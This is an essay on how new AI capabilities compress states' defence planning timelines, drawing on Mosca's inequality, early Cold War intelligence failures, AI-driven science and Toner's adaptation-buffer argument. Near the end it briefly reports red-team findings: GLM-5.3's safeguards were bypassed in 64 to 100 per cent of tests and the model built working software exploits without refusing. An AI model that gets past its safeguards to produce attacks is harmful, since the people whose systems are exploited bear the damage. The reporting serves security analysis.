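# How a New AI Capability Can Change the Security Timelines of States

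## How states set their calendars for future threats

Governments prepare for many serious threats years before those threats exist. A navy orders submarines that must hide from sensors nobody has built, and a standards agency chooses new encryption to withstand computers still in development. Each decision depends on two estimates: when an adversary will be able to do a particular harm, and how long the protection will take to put in place. Both periods can last many years. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American vessel to carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even a modest modification to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, as Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). A government commits money to such work over a planning horizon, the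 span of future years it plans for, and starting again with a different date is expensive.

A growing number of analysts argue that a single AI model can disrupt these calendars. If a model can do something planners had expected only later, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding a novice through dangerous laboratory work, plans made for the later date no longer fit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made this argument prominent in 2026. Whether the argument is right depends on what the model can do, who can use it, and how fast defenders can respond.

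A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How soon an adversary gains its abilities depends a good deal on how the developer distributes it. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor them and cut off their access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour), run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot withdraw access afterwards. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government judges that a model changes a risk and calls for a response. When an open-weight model crosses a threshold, the ability becomes widely available on the day of release, whereas a closed model can cross the same threshold while every adversary is still far from having anything like it.

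That difference is easy to lose, because public debate tends to run three dates together:

- the first demonstration, when somebody shows that a thing can be done at all;
- availability to adversaries, when a hostile state or group can do it reliably enough to matter;
- completed defence, when protection actually works, as opposed to when a minister announces it or a legislature pays for it.

A headline about a test result reports the first demonstration of a capability. Someone who replies that no attack has happened is referring to whether adversaries have the capability yet, and a ministry with a 2030 target is referring to when its defence will be complete. All three may be correct because they concern different events. The state is in danger only if adversaries get the capability before the defence is finished, and a demonstration alone does not show whether they will.

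### Mosca's inequality and the time margin

The clearest established example of this reasoning comes from cryptography. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, would break the public-key encryption used across the internet. The mathematician Michele Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations must replace their encryption before anyone builds such a machine. They must do so even sooner if they need to keep secrets for a long time, because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists.

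Mosca's inequality puts this into three quantities. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), replacing its encryption takes 7 years (y), and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in 12 years (z). A message sent under the old encryption just before the replacement is finished in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but the adversary can read it from year 12. The shortfall is x + y − z = 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years.

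A message sent today needs protection only until year 10, two years before anyone can break it, so the common claim that the secret is already exposed is slightly too strong for these numbers. The exposed messages are the ones the organisation will send between year 2 and year 7. To avoid the problem at its normal pace, the organisation should have started five years ago. Now it must do seven years' work in two, or stop sending long-lived secrets in the meantime.

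When a state should start preparing depends heavily on y, the time it needs to replace the vulnerable technology. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts encryption, a foundation that takes many years to replace, with an ordinary software bug, which a programmer can patch once someone finds it. A state can therefore need to start preparing much earlier for one threat than for another with the same arrival date.

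The same subtraction works outside cryptography. Define the preparation window as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its availability to adversaries, and the lead time as the time a defence needs from decision to working protection. Then

time margin = preparation window − lead time.

If the margin is negative, the defence arrives too late. The formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that governments decide on the day of the demonstration. Each year of deliberation reduces the margin by a year. The formula also works for Mosca's example, with two changes. Time is counted from today instead of from a demonstration, and the effective deadline moves from year 12 to year 2 because the secrets must be protected for ten years. Two years are available and seven are needed, so the margin is again −5 years.

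If planners expect a threat to arrive in six years and need five years to build their defence, they have a margin of one year. A new AI capability can change this margin in three ways.

The capability may bring the threat date forward. If a model does part of the adversary's research and shortens the window from six years to four, the margin falls from +1 year to −1 year.

The new model may instead reveal that the planners had misjudged the threat date. In that case, the model does not help the adversary's programme, but its arrival shows that the window was always four years and the margin always −1. The margin is the same as if the adversary had sped up, but in that case the old forecasting method would still be sound, at least for a world without the new model. A misjudgement casts doubt on the method and on every other date the planners produced with it.

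The capability may also shorten the defender's lead time. If the model helps engineers finish the defence in three years instead of five, the margin in the shortened window goes back to +1. So counting only the attacker's gains is not enough to show that anyone is less safe. But faster engineering does not help the defender if the slow part of the job is something a model cannot speed up, such as pouring concrete or getting a budget through a legislature.

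### The first Soviet atomic bomb

States have been surprised before by how soon a rival gained a new weapon. Between 1946 and 1949, the Office of Reports and Estimates, then the analytical arm of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was responsible for predicting when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its forecasts. On 31 October 1946, the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that such estimates were "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947, they thought a bomb before 1953 was doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948, they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

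The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified record for the National Security Archive, notes that on 20 September CIA analysts, who had not been told of the detection, issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

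The analysts were so far off because they had little direct evidence and reasoned from what they thought they knew about the Soviet Union's uranium supply and the length of the American project. In a June 1947 report, they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor. The United States had reached that stage in December 1942, thirty-one months before its first test in July 1945. Thirty-one months after June 1947 is January 1950, the date the report gave as the "absolute lower limit".

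The analysts had better evidence available. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts set the report aside because it did not fit their figures for Soviet uranium reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys that had missed usable deposits in the Urals. The American timetable was also a poor guide because, as Steury points out, the Soviets had help from espionage and German scientists, and they knew that a bomb could work.

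The analysts' error was small or large depending on which of their forecasts is used. Their earliest date, the "absolute lower limit", was off by about four months, and their most probable date by nearly four years. The CIA's director told Congress that the error was "a few months", while a senator on the committee thought it a very bad mis-estimate. A planner who had prepared for the earliest date would have been nearly ready, but one who had prepared for the most probable date would have been far from ready.

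In terms of the time margin, Washington had misjudged the threat date. The test showed it how far along the Soviet programme already was, but did not accelerate that programme. The test also did not mean that the weapon was available for military use. The Americans first demonstrated a bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union exploded a device four years later, but according to Burr the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The window therefore lasted four years if the threat is taken to be a single bomb, or eight if it is taken to be an arsenal.

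American planners dated the Soviet nuclear threat by estimating when the Soviet arsenal would be large enough to damage the United States seriously. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of national strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. A group under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote the review, which became the National Security Council's *NSC-68* of April 1950. The intelligence figures that the council used put the Soviet stockpile at 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950, 25 to 40 a year later, and 200 by mid-1954. According to a calculation reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, if 40 to 60 per cent of 200 bombs reached their targets, about 100 would explode on American soil, enough to cause that serious damage. *NSC-68* therefore treated the day the Soviet Union would have its two-hundredth bomb as "a critical date". This was in effect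 a capability threshold, and 1954 became known as the "year of maximum danger".

That date was conditional. The forecast of serious damage assumed a surprise attack and American defences no better than those already in the programme. The drafters argued that a rapid build-up would strengthen those defences, so that the date would be, "so to speak, pushed into the future". The date was also probably too early, whereas the government's earlier estimates had been too late. Burr's handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 is well below the 25 to 40 bombs forecast for the middle of that year, although the forecast was of what Soviet factories could produce, not of weapons ready for use.

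The sequence of decisions in Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998) suggests that the link between the Soviet atomic test and the American rearmament that followed was indirect. In January 1950, more than three months after announcing the test, Truman asked Congress for a defence budget of about $13 billion, nearly 10 per cent less than the year before. In April he withheld approval of NSC-68 and asked what it would cost. North Korea invaded the South in June, and Truman adopted its conclusions only at the end of September. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze from Cornell University Press, says this decision meant tripling the defence budget for the following year.

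The United States then brought the deadline itself forward, but again a revised estimate was not enough to prompt the change. In September 1950 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the intelligence agencies now expected the most critical period in 1952, two years earlier than the plan assumed, and proposed bringing the targets forward. The other chiefs declined. In late November Chinese armies drove the United Nations forces out of North Korea. On 6 December the chiefs asked for the change they had rejected in September, and on 14 December Truman approved it. The forces planned for 1954, including 18 Army divisions and 95 Air Force wings, now had to be ready by 30 June 1952. Officials had changed their beliefs within weeks of the test, but they did not change the plan until fifteen months after it, when the country was at war.

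Truman's successor objected to planning defence around a single date. Eisenhower (1953), in *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security*, told listeners that defence could not rest on the theory of "a D-day of desperate danger" to which the government geared all its plans. The argument suited him because he had a budget to cut, and most of the address is about deficits and taxes. But planning to a single date had created a real financial problem. His administration had inherited a spending schedule that would peak in 1954 and 1955, just as tax revenues were due to fall, and he wanted a defence that the country could carry "for a long and indefinite period of time".

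## The view that faster science will outrun weapons programmes

Some weapons now on order must last nearly as long as the defence Eisenhower wanted. The United States plans to keep the Columbia-class submarine, the F-35 fighter and its next land-based nuclear missile in service until late this century. Generous and colleagues argue that such plans depend on a country developing its defences as fast as science and technology give adversaries new ways to defeat them. They expect AI to speed up science so much that the defences fall behind.

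### Why long-lived weapons depend on slow science

Submarine designers do not need to know what sensors an enemy will have in 2080 if science moves slowly enough for the navy to notice a new kind of sensor and refit its boats in time. This approach fails when science advances further during a refit than the refit can make up for. If a refit takes ten years and the enemy's research continues at its ordinary pace, the refitted boat faces threats ten years newer than those its designers knew. If the research goes four times as fast, the boat faces threats that would ordinarily have taken forty years to develop, and the navy has to start another refit at once.

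AI would reduce the time margin for many weapons at once, because it would shorten their preparation windows while the lead time of each stayed the same. AI might also help engineers design the refits, but Generous and colleagues are unsure whether any credible modification would protect current systems from the weaknesses AI could find. They would prefer that the United States prepare a wide variety of weapons, including designs it once developed and chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery defeats them all. They concede that this could start an arms race.

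They expect faster science largely because AI would make research cheaper. Six experts at $20,000 a month each cost about $1.4 million a year, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year on a hard problem such as factoring large numbers, on which some codes depend. They estimate that an AI system can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If a thousand attempts cost $300, or 30 cents each, the AI system is the better buy as long as each attempt has more than about one five-millionth of the team's chance of success.

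That calculation holds only where answers are cheap to check. If every attempt needed a $1,000 laboratory test, the AI system's attempts would have to be about 1/1,400 as good as the team's idea, a much harder standard to meet. Generous and colleagues count the design of shaped charges (explosives that focus their force to pierce armour) and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose answers are cheap to check. This is plausible for software that sorts recorded sounds, but less so for a new charge or sensor, which somebody must eventually build and test.

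### Three extrapolations from the recent past

To show that AI has already disrupted the expected timing of scientific advances, Generous and colleagues compare what AI achieved with what an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 would have forecast by extending the existing rate of progress. As test cases, they chose protein structure for its relevance to biosecurity, weather simulation because weapons designers use similar physics, and new materials for their use in hypersonic missiles, armour and stealth.

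Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists have long wanted to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested their predictions every two years against unpublished structures. Generous and colleagues put accuracy on the most complex proteins at about 14 per cent in 1994 and 32 per cent in 2016, a gain of about 0.8 points a year. An analyst who projected that rate forward would have expected accuracy to reach 80 per cent in about 2075. AlphaFold2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached that level in 2020, more than fifty years earlier. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that it usually scored above 80 on the competition's 100-point scale, even on the hardest proteins.

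But progress before AlphaFold2 was uneven. According to Lupas and colleagues, scores improved in the early competitions and then barely moved between 2002 and 2016. An analyst would have made a better forecast by looking at the components of the problem than by looking only at those fourteen years, which might have suggested that it would never be solved. By comparing related proteins, biologists can infer which parts of a folded protein touch, and the best predictor's precision at this rose from 26.7 per cent in 2014 to 74.4 per cent in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. Scores for whole structures then rose too, with the best models going from around 40 on hard targets in the 2016 competition to over 60 in 2018. Another gain of that size would bring them to 80 in 2020, which is what happened.

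An analyst who revised the forecast in 2018 could therefore have predicted the date correctly two years ahead. Two years' notice would not have helped a programme that needs ten years to modify a weapon. The protein case supports the Los Alamos argument better as an example of short notice than as a jump of fifty years.

AlphaFold2 also had decades of laboratory work to learn from. The same methods have done much less where such records are thin. In the 2024 competition, deep learning was still no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a related molecule. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) suggests the most likely reason is that biologists have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. A sudden advance is therefore more likely on a military problem with a large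 archive of measurements than on one with a handful of test firings.

The speed-up in the weather example is 45,000 times, or about 15.5 doublings. Computers that double in speed every 18 months would need about 23 years (15.5 × 1.5) to run an old program that much faster. The AI model FourCastNet appeared in 2022, so computers would reach that speed around 2045.

The figure of 45,000 compares the computer time that FourCastNet and a leading physics-based model need for a forecast, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains. It leaves out training, which took a little over an hour on 3,072 processors in the version that Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) describe in *FourCastNet*. They also describe the model's accuracy as "approaching" the state of the art, so the slower method was still somewhat better. A physics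 model can also run faster if its users accept a coarser answer, so a fair comparison needs equal accuracy or equal running time. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that AI had beaten standard methods of simulating fluids, and found that 60 had used an unfairly weak competitor. When they reran ten of the comparisons against stronger methods, the standard method won seven. FourCastNet is not among the 76, but its speed figure also raises the question of whether the comparison was fair.

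Because the extrapolation counts doublings, a much smaller speed-up would change it little. A speed-up of 1,000, 45 times smaller than claimed, would still equal ten doublings, or 15 years of hardware progress, which is only eight years less than the original estimate. A more serious difficulty is that a weather model is trained on a long record of real weather, whereas a weapons designer often wants to simulate conditions that nobody has measured. McGreivy and Hakim list accuracy in unfamiliar conditions among the serious concerns about AI solvers.

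### The disputed crystals

The materials example produces the longest delay and has attracted the most criticism. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that GNoME, another DeepMind system, had discovered 381,000 stable crystals. Generous and colleagues round this to nearly 400,000 and divide it by a traditional rate of about 2,500 a year, which gives 160 years.

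GNoME proposes a crystal, which counts as "stable" if a quantum-mechanical simulation estimates that its energy at absolute zero is lower than that of any competing combination of compounds. Nobody has to make the crystal for it to count, though experimenters working independently had made 736 of GNoME's crystals when Merchant and colleagues published.

Chemists soon asked how many of the rest could exist. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) reported that about 42,000 entries, 11 per cent of the database, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. It also identified a more widespread fault in how the simulation treats elements so similar that they swap places freely in a real crystal. The simulation gives each element a fixed position and so registers a new compound, where a laboratory would probably produce a disordered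 version of a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and matched all of them to known structures. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) later traced the database's excess of rare, low-symmetry structures to the same artificial ordering.

The list still has some value. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) put 554,054 GNoME structures at or very near the limit of stability through two tests of whether a chemist could make them, and 92,310 passed both. At 2,500 a year that is still 37 years of discoveries, although a fair comparison would put the 2,500 through the same tests. Novelty is also a matter of degree. In a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals, *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found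 that nearly all the combinations of elements were missing from the modern experimental record, but about three quarters of the crystals combined their elements in familiar proportions. A new combination of elements in a known arrangement can still make a useful material, but new arrangements seem harder for AI to find. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one that was discovered by ordinary laboratory exploration and that two leading AI generators then failed to reproduce.

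The most direct evidence comes from attempts to make predicted compounds. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to make 34 compounds from three other databases. Most did not form as predicted. Three were previously unreported compounds with a predicted structure, and a fourth had a new structure that the researchers had not been aiming for. Other groups' results vary widely. The paper describes one group that made 15 of its 16 targets, in a well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15.

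Robots can speed up the laboratory as well. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, made 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Its developers originally reported 40 successes, but in a correction this year they classed four as inconclusive and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction software. At 57 attempts every 17 days, a single such laboratory would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once, so a state hoping to exploit the list would have to build many laboratories or choose its targets well. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues took the second approach in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) and made 7 of 16 chosen targets in three days, though six of the seven turned out to be in the literature already.

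The straight-line baseline is a reasonable picture of how planners think, since a planner in 2015 had little else to go on, and all three fields did surprise people. But it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up science. Generous and colleagues chose their fields after the successes had happened, and a list that included RNA would look less dramatic. The extrapolations also count different things: a prediction that experiments confirmed, a faster calculation, and a catalogue of mostly untested proposals. The protein case is the only one in which AI delivered the finished result decades ahead of the baseline.

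### Submarines that an enemy can find

Jason Pruet, one of the Los Alamos authors, later made the argument more concrete with colleagues at OpenAI in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). In their example, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years then bring a hundred years of progress, so sensors in 2040 are as good as planners would have expected in 2130. In 2040, the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines will not yet have made its first deployment. If the class retires in about 2080, its designers needed to consider only the science expected by that date, and the science of 2040 would already be fifty years ahead of it.

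The danger would begin well before 2040. If sensing advanced at ten times the expected pace from 2030, it would make fifty years of progress in five and reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035, only four years after the first boat is due.

Submarines matter to nuclear deterrence because an enemy cannot destroy them without finding them. A state that could eliminate all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack might be tempted to try, but if some of those weapons are hidden at sea, it must expect retaliation. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines in this way, and all of Britain's nuclear weapons are carried on them. If an enemy could track the submarines, their owner would fear losing them in the first hours of a war, which would give both sides a reason to strike early.

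To prevent retaliation from submarines, an attacker would have to locate nearly every one at sea at the same time and follow each long enough to hit it, since a single survivor could still destroy many cities. The United States would also have its land-based missiles and bombers. But a lesser advance could be destabilising if it led a government to suspect that its submarines were no longer safe.

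Pruet and colleagues describe one way such an advance could happen. Superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, can detect the faint magnetic disturbance that a submarine's metal hull causes. Existing ones need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI might suggest a compound that works at higher temperatures and help separate the submarine's signal from the surrounding noise.

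A good deal of physical work separates those two contributions. Chemists must make the compound, and experience with predicted crystals suggests that such attempts will often fail. If they succeed, they must confirm that it superconducts. Engineers must then turn it into a rugged detector, and a navy must test it against real submarines in different waters and seasons. After that, factories must produce the detectors in large numbers and ships must spread them across an ocean. AI may improve the planning of sea trials, but it cannot shorten the seasons they must cover or, by itself, supply factories or ships.

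The effect of these slow steps can be calculated. Let p be the share of the work, measured in time at the old pace, that AI makes ten times faster, and suppose the rest goes no faster than before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/10).

The shares in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Progress from 2030 to 2040 | Year sensing reaches the level expected for 2080 |
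|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 times | 100 years | 2035 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 times | 36 years | 2044 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 18 years | 2057 |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 times | 12 years | 2071 |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires AI to speed up every step of research. If half the work stays slow, research as a whole will go less than twice as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. Yet even then, sensors otherwise expected in 2080 would arrive in 2057, when the Columbia class should have more than twenty years left to serve. The navy could complete three ten-year modifications by that date, but not even one before 2035. The example also leaves out the possibility that the navy could use AI to make submarines quieter.

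### The evidence on military science so far

Pruet and colleagues present the tenfold figure as a supposition. In February 2026 they wrote that there were "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it forward. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is also a tenfold speedup, compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could instead slow science down if good predictions let researchers keep using a wrong theory for longer.

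One of the few measurements since then comes from Song and colleagues. Their AI agents tested two million candidate rules for telling plausible crystals from implausible ones and kept eight. In a search for crystals that resist compression, screening with those rules removed up to 67 per cent of the simulations and kept 99 per cent of the crystals that met the target. This is a real gain in a field with military uses, but it speeds up only one step of the search, which is done on a computer, and Song and colleagues say that researchers now produce candidates far faster than they can validate them.

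The published evidence from 2026 therefore fits the middle rows of the table better than the top one, at least for anything that somebody has to build. It is less informative about problems whose solutions a computer can check from start to finish. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics. The Los Alamos calculation about attempts that take few resources applies almost in full there, so a military surprise in the near future is more likely to be an algorithm than a new sensor.

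Neither paper identifies such a surprise. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not led to any breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority. Three months later, Pruet and colleagues said that nobody had confirmed an AI-assisted breakthrough in high-temperature superconductors. Generous and colleagues argue that the lack of public examples should not reassure anyone, because a country with a decisive discovery would keep it secret. This is a fair point about algorithms, which a small team can develop secretly in a data centre, but it is weaker for submarine detection, because a rival would struggle to test and lay thousands of sensors across an ocean without anyone noticing.

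They propose that the United States use large numbers of AI agents at its national laboratories to search for weaknesses in its own weapons. Los Alamos would benefit from that spending, and OpenAI would benefit if more people believed its products can transform science. Still, the proposal has merit because it would measure the speed-up instead of assuming it.

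## The view that a countdown starts at the first demonstration

An ability contained in an AI model is much easier to pass on than a new undersea sensor. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can copy them, whereas an enemy who wants the sensor has to manufacture it and lay it across an ocean. In April 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a dangerous ability will spread from the few firms that first achieve it, and that governments should treat the time before it spreads as a limited period for building defences.

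She writes about misuse by criminals and terrorists, and she accepts most of the case for worrying about it. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. But she doubts that anyone can keep a model this capable away from criminals and terrorists for long.

### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

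Once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, even though each new leading model tends to cost more to train than the last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

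A rough calculation shows what falling costs do to attempts at control. Suppose the cost of a fixed ability keeps falling tenfold every two years. If the first developer spends C and an adversary can afford B, the adversary can train an equivalent model after

2 × log₁₀(C / B) years.

At this rate, an ability that first costs $100 million comes within reach of a group with $1 million after four years. Making training ten times more expensive for that group would gain governments two years, and a hundred times more expensive would gain them four. The rate is only illustrative, since it comes from one model and one vendor's offer, but at any steady rate of decline, a higher price delays the adversary without stopping it. The adversary may also not need to train a model, because it can use a comparable open-weight one as soon as somebody releases it. In mid-2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security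 Institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity.

Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy goal. A frontier target concerns the best models at a given time, such as how many countries can train them. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, however old or small the model that provides it. Export controls on chips are useful for frontier targets, because training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and a government has some chance of noticing where they go. The controls are weak against a fixed ability, which may soon need only eight chips in a basement. A 2026 article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, similarly concluded that controls can slow a rival's path to the frontier but are unlikely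 to work against technology that spreads through open-weight releases.

Toner explains the difference with an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In it, advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how far it must be enriched. Inspectors could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Real bombs never became this easy to make, which is one reason nuclear controls have lasted. Bernardi and colleagues expect the same problem for AI regulation that applies above an absolute level of capability, since it would cover ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, private individuals.

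### What the time is for

Toner calls the time between an ability first appearing in AI models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". This is the preparation window from the defender's side, when a government knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can act before they do it. She suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the best available models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

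Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm once an AI ability has spread, from measures that change which abilities exist or who has them. Climate policy makes the same distinction between preparing for a warmer world and cutting emissions. Adaptation can work at three points. If terrorists used AI to attack infrastructure, for example, better detection and prosecution would discourage attempts, AI tools that repair software flaws would make attempts fail, and backup power in hospitals would limit the damage when one succeeded.

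These measures have very different lead times. A hospital can install generators without waiting for operators to replace software across the whole electricity grid. A country may have a negative time margin for one defence and a positive margin for another, so it makes more sense to assess the readiness of each defence separately.

### The case for restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is better known for proposing that great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but it also sets out a detailed plan for nonproliferation.

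Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's buyer, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be, and the chips could transmit their location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would protect their model weights (the parameters) against terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues do not think firms can realistically keep out a superpower's spies, and they expect trying would drive away foreign researchers. Models offered to the public would refuse dangerous requests, and firms would verify the identity of scientists who needed fuller access. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

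Advocates of tracking chips argue that computing power largely determines what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used in training and performance on standard tests. This supports control of the frontier, but it does not show that a particular ability will always need the same amount of computing power. Toner objects that the amount falls over time.

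The ban on releasing expert virologist models is harder to argue against. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, and a pathogen can reproduce itself, so a single failure of defence could cause a catastrophe. Nobody can be confident that the defences would hold, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

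The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, although Toner reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely. She supports holding back open releases for months or years, and she favours some of their chip controls, provided the purpose is to limit who can reach the frontier.

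They still disagree about where governments should put most of their effort. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, warned in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that trying to keep models from bad actors may take money and political attention away from cyber defence. If it does, the restriction lengthens both the window and the lead time, and the margin may not improve.

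### Two ways to gain time

Suppose adversaries will have an ability two years after its first demonstration and the defence takes three years, so the margin is −1 year. The margin rises to zero if developers agree to keep comparable models private for another year, or if a government sees the ability coming a year before the demonstration and starts work then. Toner recommends both measures. In her version the countdown can begin with a clear forecast, and in April 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so.

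Delay also hurts people who mean no harm. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that it postpones useful inventions, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer says about its model. A delay also lasts only until the first capable developer decides to release its model. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Chinese government could impose a much longer delay. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

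An early forecast does not affect users' access, but it may be wrong, and officials may decline to act on it, as the American chiefs of staff did in September 1950.

### The countdown of 2026

Anthropic and Z.ai provided the first full trial of Toner's idea. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex attacks on software without human help, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after the announcement. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models of similar ability "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. Anthropic sells closed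 models, so it gains if open ones look dangerous. But in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) also had GLM-5.3 build working attacks, and met no refusals.

The ability spread as Toner predicted, and quickly. It is less clear whether the defenders used their head start well, because a flaw must still be repaired after it is found. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that AI has so far sped up the search for flaws more than their repair. Developers must test each repair because a bad one can do great damage, as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did to airports in 2024. Hospitals and water companies often lack the staff to install repairs promptly. Publishing a repair can even help attackers for a while, because they can work out the flaw from it and attack anyone who has not yet updated.

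Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted window to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for about two years but did not vaccinate enough of its elderly, and many people died when the restrictions ended. For software, they propose a government programme that would decide which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them.

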